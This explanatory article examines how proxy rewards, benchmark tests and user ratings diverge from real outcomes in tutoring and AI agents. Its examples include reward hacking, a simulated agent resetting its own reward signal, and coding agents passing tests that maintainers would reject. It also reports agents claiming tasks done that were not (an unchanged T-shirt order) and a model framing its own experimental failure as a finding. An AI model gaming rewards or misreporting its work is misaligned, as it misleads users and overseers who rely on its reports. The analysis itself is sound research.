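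Help designed for teaching has also done well. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a test with 274 people. Those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT gained 17 per cent, and those who got no help gained 1.85 per cent. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five UK schools. Pupils solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics after tutoring by a model that Google had adapted for teaching, and 60.7 per cent after tutoring by people alone. That trial compares two kinds of help, so it doesn't show how pupils would have done with neither.

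Success with help can accompany better, unchanged or worse performance without it, and records of the assisted work don't show which. Fan (2026) makes this point in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* about the usage data AI companies collect, which cover tasks and outputs but not what people can do alone. Fan proposes linking these data to independent tests, with users' consent, and randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

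### Gaming the tutor

Long before chatbots, students found ways to get right answers without working them out. Many older tutoring programs mark each entry immediately and, like ASSISTments, give the answer in the last hint. Some students click through the hints until the answer appears, or try one entry after another until the program accepts one. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) call this "gaming the system" in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*.

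Researchers who watched 70 students use a mathematics tutor saw gaming only about 3 per cent of the time, but students who gamed more often tended to score lower on a later test (correlation −0.38). This link was about as strong as the one between earlier knowledge and test score, and much stronger than the link for other off-task behaviour, such as chatting. It held after the researchers controlled for what students already knew. Like hint use, gaming may still be partly a symptom of difficulty with the problems.

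Classroom observation is slow, so Baker and colleagues also trained a detector to find gaming in the tutor's logs, using signs such as very quick entries and repeated errors. They had to separate gamers who learned little from those who did well on the test anyway, perhaps because the latter gamed on steps they already understood. A count of gaming alone would therefore mislabel some students who were doing fine.

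Requesting the final hint isn't always gaming. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) suggested that some students use it as a worked example, reading the answer and explaining it to themselves. The researchers used the time students spent after the hint to distinguish this from copying, and their measure predicted learning. A reward that subtracts the same credit for every hint penalizes both uses equally.

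In these studies, the students game the program, but a tutor trained with a reward of one point per right answer could learn to increase its reward by offering more hints to students who click straight through to the answer.

### Hint reliance in language models

Success with a hint can also fail to carry over in language models. A common way to train a model on mathematics is to have it write several solutions to a question, give each a reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer, and make the successful ones more likely. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is

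$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If each attempt at a question is independent and has probability $p$ of being right, the chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers is 99 per cent for $p = 0.5$ but 8 per cent for $p = 0.01$. When all attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question because there are no differences in reward to compare. Adding a hint can produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, but the model will later have to work without hints.

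Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a success depends on the hint. For a question $q$, a hint $h$ and a written solution $\tau$, they define *hint reliance* as

$$\rho(\tau; q, h) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q + h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability that the model writes this solution with or without the hint. A value of 0 means that the solution is equally likely either way. A hint that suggests factoring an expression names a strategy the model might have found alone, so solutions that follow it may have low reliance. A hint that gives the factors does the key step, and solutions that use it are likely to have high reliance.

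Let $p_h$ be the success rate with the hint, $p$ the rate without it, and $\rho_c$ the average reliance of correct hinted solutions. The probability of any correct solution is the success rate times the probability of that solution among the correct ones. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$\rho_c = \log \frac{p_h}{p} + D$$

where $D$ measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions and is never negative. It follows that

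$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}$$

If a hint raises the success rate to 0.5 and correct solutions have an average reliance of 0.7, the model must already succeed at least about 25 per cent of the time without the hint. If the average reliance is 5, this guaranteed minimum drops to 0.3 per cent. The true rate may be higher, because the hint may have led the model to a different method. The bound describes the current model and doesn't predict how much it will learn from the hinted solutions.

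Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write the hints. Its reward rises when a hint produces a mix of right and wrong answers and falls as reliance on the hints increases. For comparison, they trained a version without the penalty for reliance. The figures below are average accuracies, in per cent, on tests without hints.

| Training | Llama 3B, mathematics | Llama 3B, other subjects | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, other subjects |
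|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| Hints, no penalty for reliance | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Hints, penalty for reliance | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

Most hints evidently taught the model something, since training with hints beat training without them even when there was no penalty. The penalty added another 0.8 to 1.8 points. Without it, reliance rose steadily during training, and the hints grew longer and included more of the algebra. In two examples from the paper, the longer hints led to success rates of 0.38 and 0.50, while the shorter hints from the penalised version both led to 0.13. In these two cases, the success rate with hints was higher for the kind of hint that left the model weaker on its own.

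The penalty could miss a hint that gives away the final answer. One of the shorter hints, about the diagonal of a trapezoid, puts the result "just above 25" when the correct answer is exactly 25. In training, the researchers divide reliance by the length of the solution so that long solutions don't get larger values. Giving away the final number may change the probability of only a few words at the end, so the average over a long solution could stay low. The division also means that the bound above does not apply to the number used in training.

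*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also tests a model with and without hints, but uses the difference to choose the model's training tasks. The program that designs the tasks gets a higher reward when the hint helps a lot, because such a task is solvable but still hard for the model alone. If the program instead received the same reward as the model, it could raise that reward by designing tasks that teach the model nothing.

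### When optimisation breaks a correlation

Changes in behaviour like these are central to how Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking: a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimising it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. To state the correlation exactly, they use the base policy's *occupancy measure*, $\mu_{\text{base}}$, which gives the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. Let $\tilde{R}$ be the proxy and $R$ the true reward, with averages $\tilde{J}$ and $J$ and standard deviations $\tilde{\sigma}$ and $\sigma$ under the base policy. $\tilde{R}$ counts as a proxy if

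$$r = E_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - \tilde{J}}{\tilde{\sigma}} \cdot \frac{R - J}{\sigma}\right] > 0$$

The base policy rules out rewards that nobody would call a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also sets the level of true reward below which a result counts as hacking, so a policy that raises the proxy a lot and the true reward only a little is disappointing but isn't hacking.

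A strong correlation between reward and outcome under the base policy gives little protection against gaming, because it provides almost no information about actions that the base policy rarely takes. Suppose that under ordinary teaching, students work out 50 per cent of problems correctly, fail 45 per cent and copy the other 5 per cent, always correctly. They gain 1 from a problem they solve, 0.5 from one they fail and 0 from one they copy. The proxy reward is one point per right answer. Its correlation with the gain is 0.69, and the average gain is 0.725. A tutor optimised for points would have students copy everything, which raises the average reward from 0.55 to 1 and lowers the average gain to 0.

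The results for GPT Base, which gave students plain GPT-4, follow a similar pattern, with ordinary practice as the baseline. Students with better earlier grades did better on both practice and the exam, so practice scores probably predicted exam scores within each condition. With GPT Base, practice scores rose, but exam scores fell below the control group's. Here, however, the students changed how they got right answers, and nobody had trained GPT Base on practice scores.

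Laidlaw and colleagues propose to limit reward hacking by subtracting a penalty from the proxy reward that grows as the new policy moves away from the base policy. They prove that this guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be weaker when the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is stronger. They recommend basing the penalty on the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes, since small changes in action can lead to very different situations. In four test settings, including traffic and blood glucose control, optimising the proxy alone reduced the true reward below the base policy's, but with the penalty it could rise above that level. The method requires a base policy that already does reasonably well, because the penalty keeps the new policy close to the base policy.

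### A satisfaction signal the agent can fill itself

Training can also break the link between reward and outcome even when the best policy under the reward would do the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained a simulated agent to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The agent earned a sparse reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal. To help the agent, Metoyer added a satisfaction signal based on three needs that grow over time. The agent relieves one need by seeing new parts of the grid, another by picking up an object, and the third by opening or closing the door.

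The total drive, $D$, is the sum of the squared needs, and the signal at each step is the fall in drive, $D_t - D_{t+1}$. Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, so the signals add up to $D_0 - D_T$. All three needs start at 0.5, so $D_0$ is 0.75 and the total reward cannot exceed that. In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agent an action that reset all its needs to zero.

| Training setup | Runs that learned the task |
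|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and satisfaction signal | 20 of 20 |
| The same, with a free reset | 1 of 20 |
| The same, with a cost of 0.01 per reset | 3 of 20 |
| The same, with a cost of 0.1 per reset | 20 of 20 |

The signal helped a lot when the agent could satisfy its needs only by acting in the grid, but it was worse than no signal when the agent could reset those needs. This failure did not show in the return from the signal. Across all the settings tested on this grid, agents with a free reset earned 0.71 to 0.74 per episode from the signal, while runs without the reset that learned the task earned 0.56 to 0.74.

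On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route that used the reset once or twice, still reached the goal and earned a total discounted return of at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about half that. Their choices stayed close to random, so the reset is better described as stopping them from learning than as something they learned to exploit. The case fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition poorly, because the optimal policy for this reward solves the task. Checking what the best policy would do under a reward can therefore miss failures that arise during training.

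The result also depends on the setting. With a different training option, the task reward alone never led to success on this grid, so the resettable signal could not do worse. In a second, easier task, agents learned in all 20 runs with or without the satisfaction signal, but in none of 20 when they could reset it.

A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored task performance in every run, although learning was slower than without the reset. Penalizing resets is safe because resetting, unlike asking for a hint, never helps with the task.

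## Automatic checks compared with human judgement of AI agents

Developers train many AI agents on pass-or-fail rewards much like the tutor's points. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a calendar. In the terms used so far, each model is a policy and each attempt at a task is an episode. A coding agent, for example, receives a bug report and changes the code. A program then tests the result, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. Tests like these also produce the scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models. If the tests overlook something users care about, training doesn't reward the agent for providing it, and the benchmark doesn't show that it is missing.

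### Code that passes the tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problem reports from 12 open-source software projects. In March 2026, METR, which measures what AI agents can do, compared the benchmark's tests with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. It used attempts by five models at 95 of the problems. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025 and are well behind today's best models.

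Of the 475 attempts, 265 (56 per cent) passed the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed all 265 and 31 of the attempts that had failed. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted at the time. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

On average, the share of attempts that maintainers would have accepted was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. But the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes, so METR divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate, for example, is adjusted to 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

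That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68 per cent baseline. With only 47 human-written changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the gap between about 18 points at the low end and about 30 at the high end. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human-written changes, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too large.

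The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not solve the reported problem or contained bugs. Others solved it but broke something else in the project. The mildest complaint was poor code quality, such as code that was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A test that gives clean and messy code the same score of 1 resembles the tutor's reward, which is the same for hinted and unaided success. Giving a 1 to code that doesn't solve the problem is a more basic fault, because the test is supposed to check whether the problem is solved.

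The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, and they put about 85 per cent of the human-written changes at least 80 per cent of the way there. When METR counted every AI-written change above that mark as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, which suggests that the maintainers were not only objecting to missing finishing touches.

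METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after reviewers comment. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality. Maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, which made reviewing harder, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

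### A gap in level and a low correlation

Benchmark scores can be far too high and still rank models perfectly. Suppose maintainers accepted exactly 38 per cent of every model's passing changes, which is close to the average in METR's study. Every model's acceptance rate would be far below its test score, but the correlation between acceptance rates and test scores across models would be 1.

The correlation across single attempts is a separate matter. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that pass the tests and $m$ the share that maintainers accept. If maintainers never accept an attempt that fails the tests, then

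$$r = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-p)}{p(1-m)}}$$

From METR's figures, $p$ is about 0.56 and $m$ is about 0.21, so the correlation is 0.46. If the maintainers had accepted passing AI-written changes as often as human-written ones, the correlation would have been 0.70. The tests therefore predict a maintainer's verdict much better than the statistics tutor's points predicted a student's gain, mostly because failing the tests is a reliable sign of bad code. Among attempts that pass, the reward is always 1, so it can't predict the verdict.

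METR does not report a correlation between test passes and maintainer acceptance across models, but its description suggests a positive relation with some large exceptions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 problems, compared with 51 for its predecessor in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. They rejected most of the extra passes for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more problems than Opus 4 but wrote better code. GPT-5 passed on 61, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. A team choosing between two models with similar scores would have learned little from the tests.

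METR also found that maintainers' acceptance rate rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than test scores did. It treats this as weak evidence, since the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the field at their release are included. Even a statistically solid difference of 9.6 points would not show that the tests were becoming less informative. Test scores in the sample rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had always accepted the same share of passing changes, about 57 per cent after adjustment, acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year, leaving a difference of 12 points, slightly more than METR found.

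### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after an earlier audit found design faults and contamination in SWE-bench Verified (some of its material was in models' training data).

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of these, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken. Since nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, the true share could be higher.

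Some of the broken tasks have tests that reject working code because it isn't written in a particular way, which the task description never mentions. In others, the description leaves out a requirement or points to the wrong behaviour. These faults make scores too low. But some tests check so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passes, which makes scores too high. The engineers saw this as the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the figure from the agent-assisted review was 4.1 per cent.

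The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70 per cent on those alone, so a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes. The model may also have guessed the details that the tasks left out, or memorised them if the original code was in its training data.

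Test errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a benchmark's average score but still lower the correlation between passing and being correct. Suppose half of all attempts are correct, and the tests reject 15 per cent of the correct ones and accept 15 per cent of the incorrect ones. The pass rate is then 50 per cent, which matches the true success rate, but 15 per cent of attempts get the wrong reward and the correlation is only 0.70.

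METR found that tests rejected valid work much less often. In its study, maintainers reviewed failed attempts at 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected valid work. With so few problems, the true share could be as high as about 19 per cent. But the difference may be real, because the makers of SWE-bench Verified had people screen out unfair tests.

### User ratings of coding agents

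Users judge the whole experience of working with an agent, not just the finished code that maintainers judge. For *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from people who used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work. Users could give the agent one to five stars after each stretch of work. The study covers 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users, but users rated only about 5 per cent of the sessions.

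Chen and colleagues randomly varied which model ran the agent. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings were 5.86 per cent higher than those of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while GPT-5's were 7.83 per cent lower than Claude Sonnet 4's. They then sorted the sessions into seven types of task and matched each type with a benchmark. The table shows how much ratings and benchmark scores changed with each switch of model.

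| Type of task | Rating, Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 | Benchmark, Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 | Rating, Claude 4 to GPT-5 | Benchmark, Claude 4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +24.2% | +22.8% | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Fixing automatic build and test runs | +20.0% | −4.4% | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing problems in existing code | +15.7% | +12.4% | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | +14.1% | +9.7% | −6.1% | +15.8% |
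| Research | +11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1% | +2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | +19.0% |

The study reports that, across task types, changes in ratings and changes in benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.66 for the switch from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 and −0.18 for the switch from Claude 4 to GPT-5. These correlations measure whether ratings rose most on the task types where benchmark scores rose most. They don't directly describe single sessions or show which model is best overall.

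Neither correlation is reliable. With seven task types, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The study also reports the second correlation as −0.11 elsewhere, and recalculating both from the table's rows gives 0.63 and +0.30. Leaving out the row on build and test runs changes the +0.30 to −0.35. The individual rating changes are also uncertain, because some are based on as few as 35 ratings. In both switches, the rating and the benchmark moved in the same direction for four of the seven task types, so the contrast between a good and a bad correlation is probably overstated.

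GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, yet users gave it lower ratings. One reason may be the mix of tasks. If all seven task types count equally, the rating changes for GPT-5 average out to almost exactly zero. But most users wanted to fix bugs or write programs from scratch, and GPT-5's ratings fell furthest for writing from scratch. A benchmark average that weights tasks differently from the users can rank the wrong model higher, even if each benchmark is accurate for its own type of task. The mix of tasks can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5 did much better than Claude on the benchmark for writing from scratch.

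Records of the sessions predicted ratings poorly. Chen and colleagues described each session by 15 features, including the kind of task, the agent's apparent mistakes, the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent uploaded its code to the project's shared repository. Predictions from their best statistical model correlated with the ratings at 0.29, explaining about 8 per cent of the variance. Three language models that read the full records did worse, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.23. Uploading code, perhaps the closest thing in the logs to a sign of finished work, correlated with the ratings at only 0.117.

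Part of the unexplained variance must be noise, because two users can rate the same work differently. The average rating was 4.07 out of 5 stars, so a ceiling effect may have weakened the correlations further. Users who sent more messages were more likely to leave a rating, so the results may apply less well to users who sent fewer.

The researchers used these predictions to fill in missing ratings when they compared models. For the two Claude models, 150 ratings each gave a 95 per cent interval for the difference of −3.95 to 11.78 per cent, which includes zero. Adding the predictions narrowed it to 1.99 to 8.06 per cent. In theory, however, predictions can shrink such an interval to no less than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of its original width, where $r$ is their correlation with the ratings. A correlation of 0.29 would make the interval only about 4 per cent narrower, and the reported narrowing would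 require one of about 0.92. The prediction model may have been trained on some of the same ratings, which would make the interval too narrow, so the preference for the newer Claude model is less certain than it looks.

### Task progress and satisfaction with voice assistants

An automatic check agreed well with users in a study of voice assistants. In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), 776 people each talked for up to ten minutes with one of seven models and rated it from 1 to 6. In 284 of the conversations, the person had a task in a simulated environment, such as booking a flight or arranging a meeting, and a program checked how many of the required steps the assistant completed.

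| Model | Steps completed | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 67.7% | 4.80 |
| GPT-4o mini with separate speech software | 64.1% | 4.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 4.43 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 55.7% | 3.52 |
| Voxtral Small | 44.0% | 3.03 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 36.6% | 3.73 |
| Ultravox | 30.1% | 2.50 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.87 across the seven models. Gan and colleagues do not report the correlation across individual conversations, which could be much lower. Their participants also rated how natural each assistant sounded, and that rating correlated with overall satisfaction at 0.97 across models but only 0.63 across conversations.

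With only seven models, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.87 correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.98. Still, the result doesn't depend on one bad policy as the brain-stimulation correlations did. Without Ultravox, the weakest model on both measures, the correlation is still 0.77. In 18 of the 21 pairs of models, the one with the higher task progress score also scored higher on satisfaction.

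The study's design probably helped the two measures agree. During the conversation, an on-screen panel showed participants which steps the assistant had completed, and they earned an extra dollar if it finished the task. The check therefore influenced the rating directly. Without such a panel, people may not notice a failure, and some customer-service agents satisfy users without solving their problems.

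Gan and colleagues nevertheless call the relation moderate and point to reversals in the ranking. GPT-4o mini audio completed 19 percentage points more of the steps than Qwen3-Omni but got slightly lower ratings. The difference in ratings is small enough to be chance, but users were still not clearly happier with the model that completed more steps. One likely reason is sound quality, which the count of completed steps does not measure. Users of GPT-4o mini audio complained unusually often about glitches and a voice that kept changing.

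The researchers also compared satisfaction in all 776 conversations with scores on a large set of audio benchmarks, and the correlation across the seven models was 0.85. So both a live check and an ordinary benchmark can sometimes give a fair idea of which models people will like, at least when the models differ in quality as much as these did.

### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

Two models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely in the quality of their work. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. But when Epoch AI graded the models by hand on tasks from its own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models tested met Epoch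 AI's standard for its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, with tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The score is the share of requirements that the model's work meets, and only 100 per cent means that Epoch AI could hand the task over.

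A model scored this way can earn most of its credit on the easy requirements. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, gave other models too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A mistake like that can ruin research that meets most of the other requirements.

In that October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 65 per cent when graded by hand. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, though, that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the capabilities index, with Fable 5.1 slightly behind. The November round had the opposite mismatch, as two models that the index did not separate got very different scores by hand. Each comparison covers only two models, and the October round had just 11 tasks, so chance could explain some of the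 mismatch. The tasks also come from a single employer, whose needs may be unusual.

Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. Benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because a program can grade them easily, so two models could have similar scores on these and still differ a lot on open-ended work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz offers the harsher explanation that GPT-6.2 Astra is good at producing what an AI grader will score highly and bad at working out what the user wants. This would be a case of training on a gameable reward. But it is one observer's impression, and the hand grading can't distinguish it from a lack of skill at open-ended work.

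Some benchmark makers have responded by changing what their checks measure. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it into the project. This is much closer to the verdict that METR collected, but the score is still a proxy unless maintainers review each change. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's results, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on this benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost per task. A company deciding whether to switch to Sol could have its own maintainers review a sample of both models' changes without knowing which model wrote them.

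## What human ratings miss

A reward may correlate poorly with human ratings partly because the ratings themselves contain errors. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. Random errors mostly cancel out in averages. A more serious problem arises if people consistently rate something other than the outcome that matters, such as how pleasant an exchange was. In that case, a reward that doesn't match their ratings could still be a better guide to the outcome.

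### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

In *GAUGE*, Amazon researchers Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared satisfaction ratings with task success in 150 written conversations between an AI agent and a customer of an online shop or an airline. The tasks came from τ²-bench, a benchmark that decides success mainly by checking whether the company's database ends up exactly as it should. Three other people read the messages a customer would see and rated each conversation from 1 to 7, without knowing whether the task had succeeded.

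The Spearman correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147. With 150 conversations, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.01, which excludes a useful positive correlation in this sample. A high satisfaction score did not indicate that the task had succeeded. The panel gave 40 conversations a satisfaction score of 5 or higher, and 23 of these (57.5 per cent) had failed, compared with 63 of the other 110 (57.3 per cent).

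Careless rating does not explain this. The three raters' scores had a Krippendorff's $\alpha$ of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small purple V-neck. The agent reported that it had made the changes, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. But the agent had left one of the orders unchanged, so the task counted as a failure.

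The researchers had also deliberately weakened some versions of the agent. One version could take only six steps, so its conversations ended before it had done what the customer wanted, and it failed every task. The conversations read like good service up to that point, and the panel gave them an average score of 4.64, the second highest among the 12 versions.

The panel rated the other three broken versions lower, with averages between 2.69 and 3.12, than the eight working ones, which averaged between 3.24 and 4.67. Across all 12 versions, the published averages give a Pearson correlation of 0.51 between satisfaction and success, which rises to 0.80 without the six-step version. The 0.51 correlation is not statistically significant, and each version's rating probably rests on only about a dozen conversations. Even so, satisfaction may help identify which versions of an agent work, even if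 it doesn't help identify which conversations succeeded.

Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar problem in mathematics tutoring. Of 31 tutoring conversations that people had rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 (38.7 per cent) had led to a wrong answer. One conversation was about a problem in which 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes but gave the total as 165 instead of 330, and the person rated the conversation 10 out of 10.

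The tutoring result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the error rate for all 50 conversations. The rate could be anywhere from 24 per cent, if every lower-rated conversation was correct, to 62 per cent, if all of those were wrong. A high rating would be a bad sign if the overall rate were 24 per cent, but quite a good one if it were 62 per cent.

No real customers took part in the customer-service study. A language model played the customers, with personalities that ranged from cooperative to rude, and the raters were onlookers who had no order at stake. A real customer might have given the T-shirt conversation a high rating that evening and a much lower one when the wrong shirt arrived. The personalities probably also weakened the correlation, because they changed the tone of a conversation independently of the agent's success. In a larger set of conversations, a language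 model rated satisfaction as a shopper would. Agents were equally successful with anxious and sceptical customers, but the two groups' average satisfaction differed by 1.2 points.

The researchers also chose the 150 conversations to include set numbers of successes and failures, so 57.5 per cent is not an estimate of how often satisfied customers leave with a failed task. In a larger set of conversations with 25 agents, 40.2 per cent of tasks failed. If the panel had rated that mix in the same way, about 40 per cent of the satisfying conversations would have been failures, and satisfaction would still not have indicated whether the task succeeded.

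Finally, the success measure is itself a coarse reward. In the T-shirt conversation, the agent got 12 of 13 actions right and scored 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. Some of the 23 failures rated satisfying may have given the customer most of what he wanted.

### Rating without seeing the result

The raters could not see what the agent had done to the database, so they had little chance of spotting the failures. They could not distinguish the T-shirt conversation from one in which the agent had changed every order. Their instructions also told them to rate how it felt to be served, and warned that service can feel great even when the agent doesn't solve the problem. For both reasons, we should expect a low correlation between their ratings and the agent's success.

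To study raters who know more, Bodhwani and colleagues had language models rate the larger set of conversations in two roles. A "shopper" saw only the visible messages and rated how the exchange felt. A "supervisor" also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and rated whether the agent had followed company policy and solved the problem. The researchers used AUC to measure how often each role rated a successful conversation above a failed one. Guessing would score 0.5; the shopper scored 0.49 and the supervisor 0.73.

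The paper concludes that a rater's access to evidence matters more than its ability. That is plausible, but the supervisor and the shopper also had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from access to evidence.

The shopper's ratings were much more useful for comparing agents. Based on the published averages for the 25 agents, the Spearman correlation between the shopper's satisfaction and the success rate is 0.84. The agents' underlying models ranged from very small ones to some of the strongest available at the time, and the weak agents were evidently unpleasant to deal with as well as unsuccessful. A team choosing between two good agents could not rely on seeing such a clear difference.

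In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave the same rater more evidence. A language model plays people of different ages, incomes and technical skill who ask an agent to do something on the web, such as hiring a freelancer. When the agent finishes, the simulated user reads its reply, sees the pages it left open and rates its work from 1 to 5. If the task was meant to change a website, the simulated user then learns what actually changed and rates the work again.

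For tasks that called for an action, the AUC was 0.62 for the first rating and 0.76 for the second. The second figure excludes tasks that don't change a site, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same runs. The simulated users at first judged 56 per cent of failed runs complete, and 27 per cent once they knew what had changed. Agents contributed to these errors by misreporting their own work. Excluding failures where the agent simply stopped at the user's request, simulated users judged 55 per cent of failed runs complete when the agent's reply was inaccurate and 41 per cent when it was accurate.

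But part of the rise in AUC is spurious. Some simulated users had asked for a draft or wanted to review the result before the agent sent anything. When an agent stopped there as asked, the benchmark's checker still recorded a failure because the original task was to send the result. Li and colleagues separate these runs from other runs that scored lower than the same model had on the original request.

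| Type of failure | Runs | First rating | Rating after seeing the site | Judged complete, first | Judged complete, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped as the user had asked | 138 | 3.69 | 1.86 | 62% | 7% |
| Other failures | 205 | 3.25 | 2.42 | 46% | 27% |

After seeing the site, the simulated users rated the agents that had followed their instructions lower than the agents that had actually failed, probably because the model playing the user also had the original task description, which made the final step part of the user's goal. The second rating therefore agreed better with the checker partly because it repeated the checker's mistake. A higher AUC shows that a rater has become more accurate only if the checker is right.

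Simulated users' ratings are also a poor guide to how people would rate the same work. Two people rated a sample of the runs and agreed only modestly with the simulated users. Weighted $\kappa$, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.37 and 0.44 for the first rating, and 0.33 and 0.30 for the second. PersonaCUABench thus shows that more evidence can change a rating a great deal, but not how much real users would gain from that evidence.

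### Judging one's own learning and speed

People can also misjudge outcomes when they rate their own experience. A student leaving a lesson can say whether the explanation was clear, but cannot yet know what she will remember in an exam.

In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues divided students in an introductory physics course at Harvard between a polished lecture and an active class, in which students worked on problems in groups before the teacher explained the solutions. The groups swapped for a second topic. Students scored higher on a test after the active class but felt they had learned less from it. The researchers suggest that students mistook the effort of active learning for a sign that it was going badly.

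Here, students rated the less effective of two teaching methods higher. Asking more students would not have helped, because many of them made the same error. A tutor trained on students' own estimates of how much they had learned could learn to replace practice with smooth explanations.

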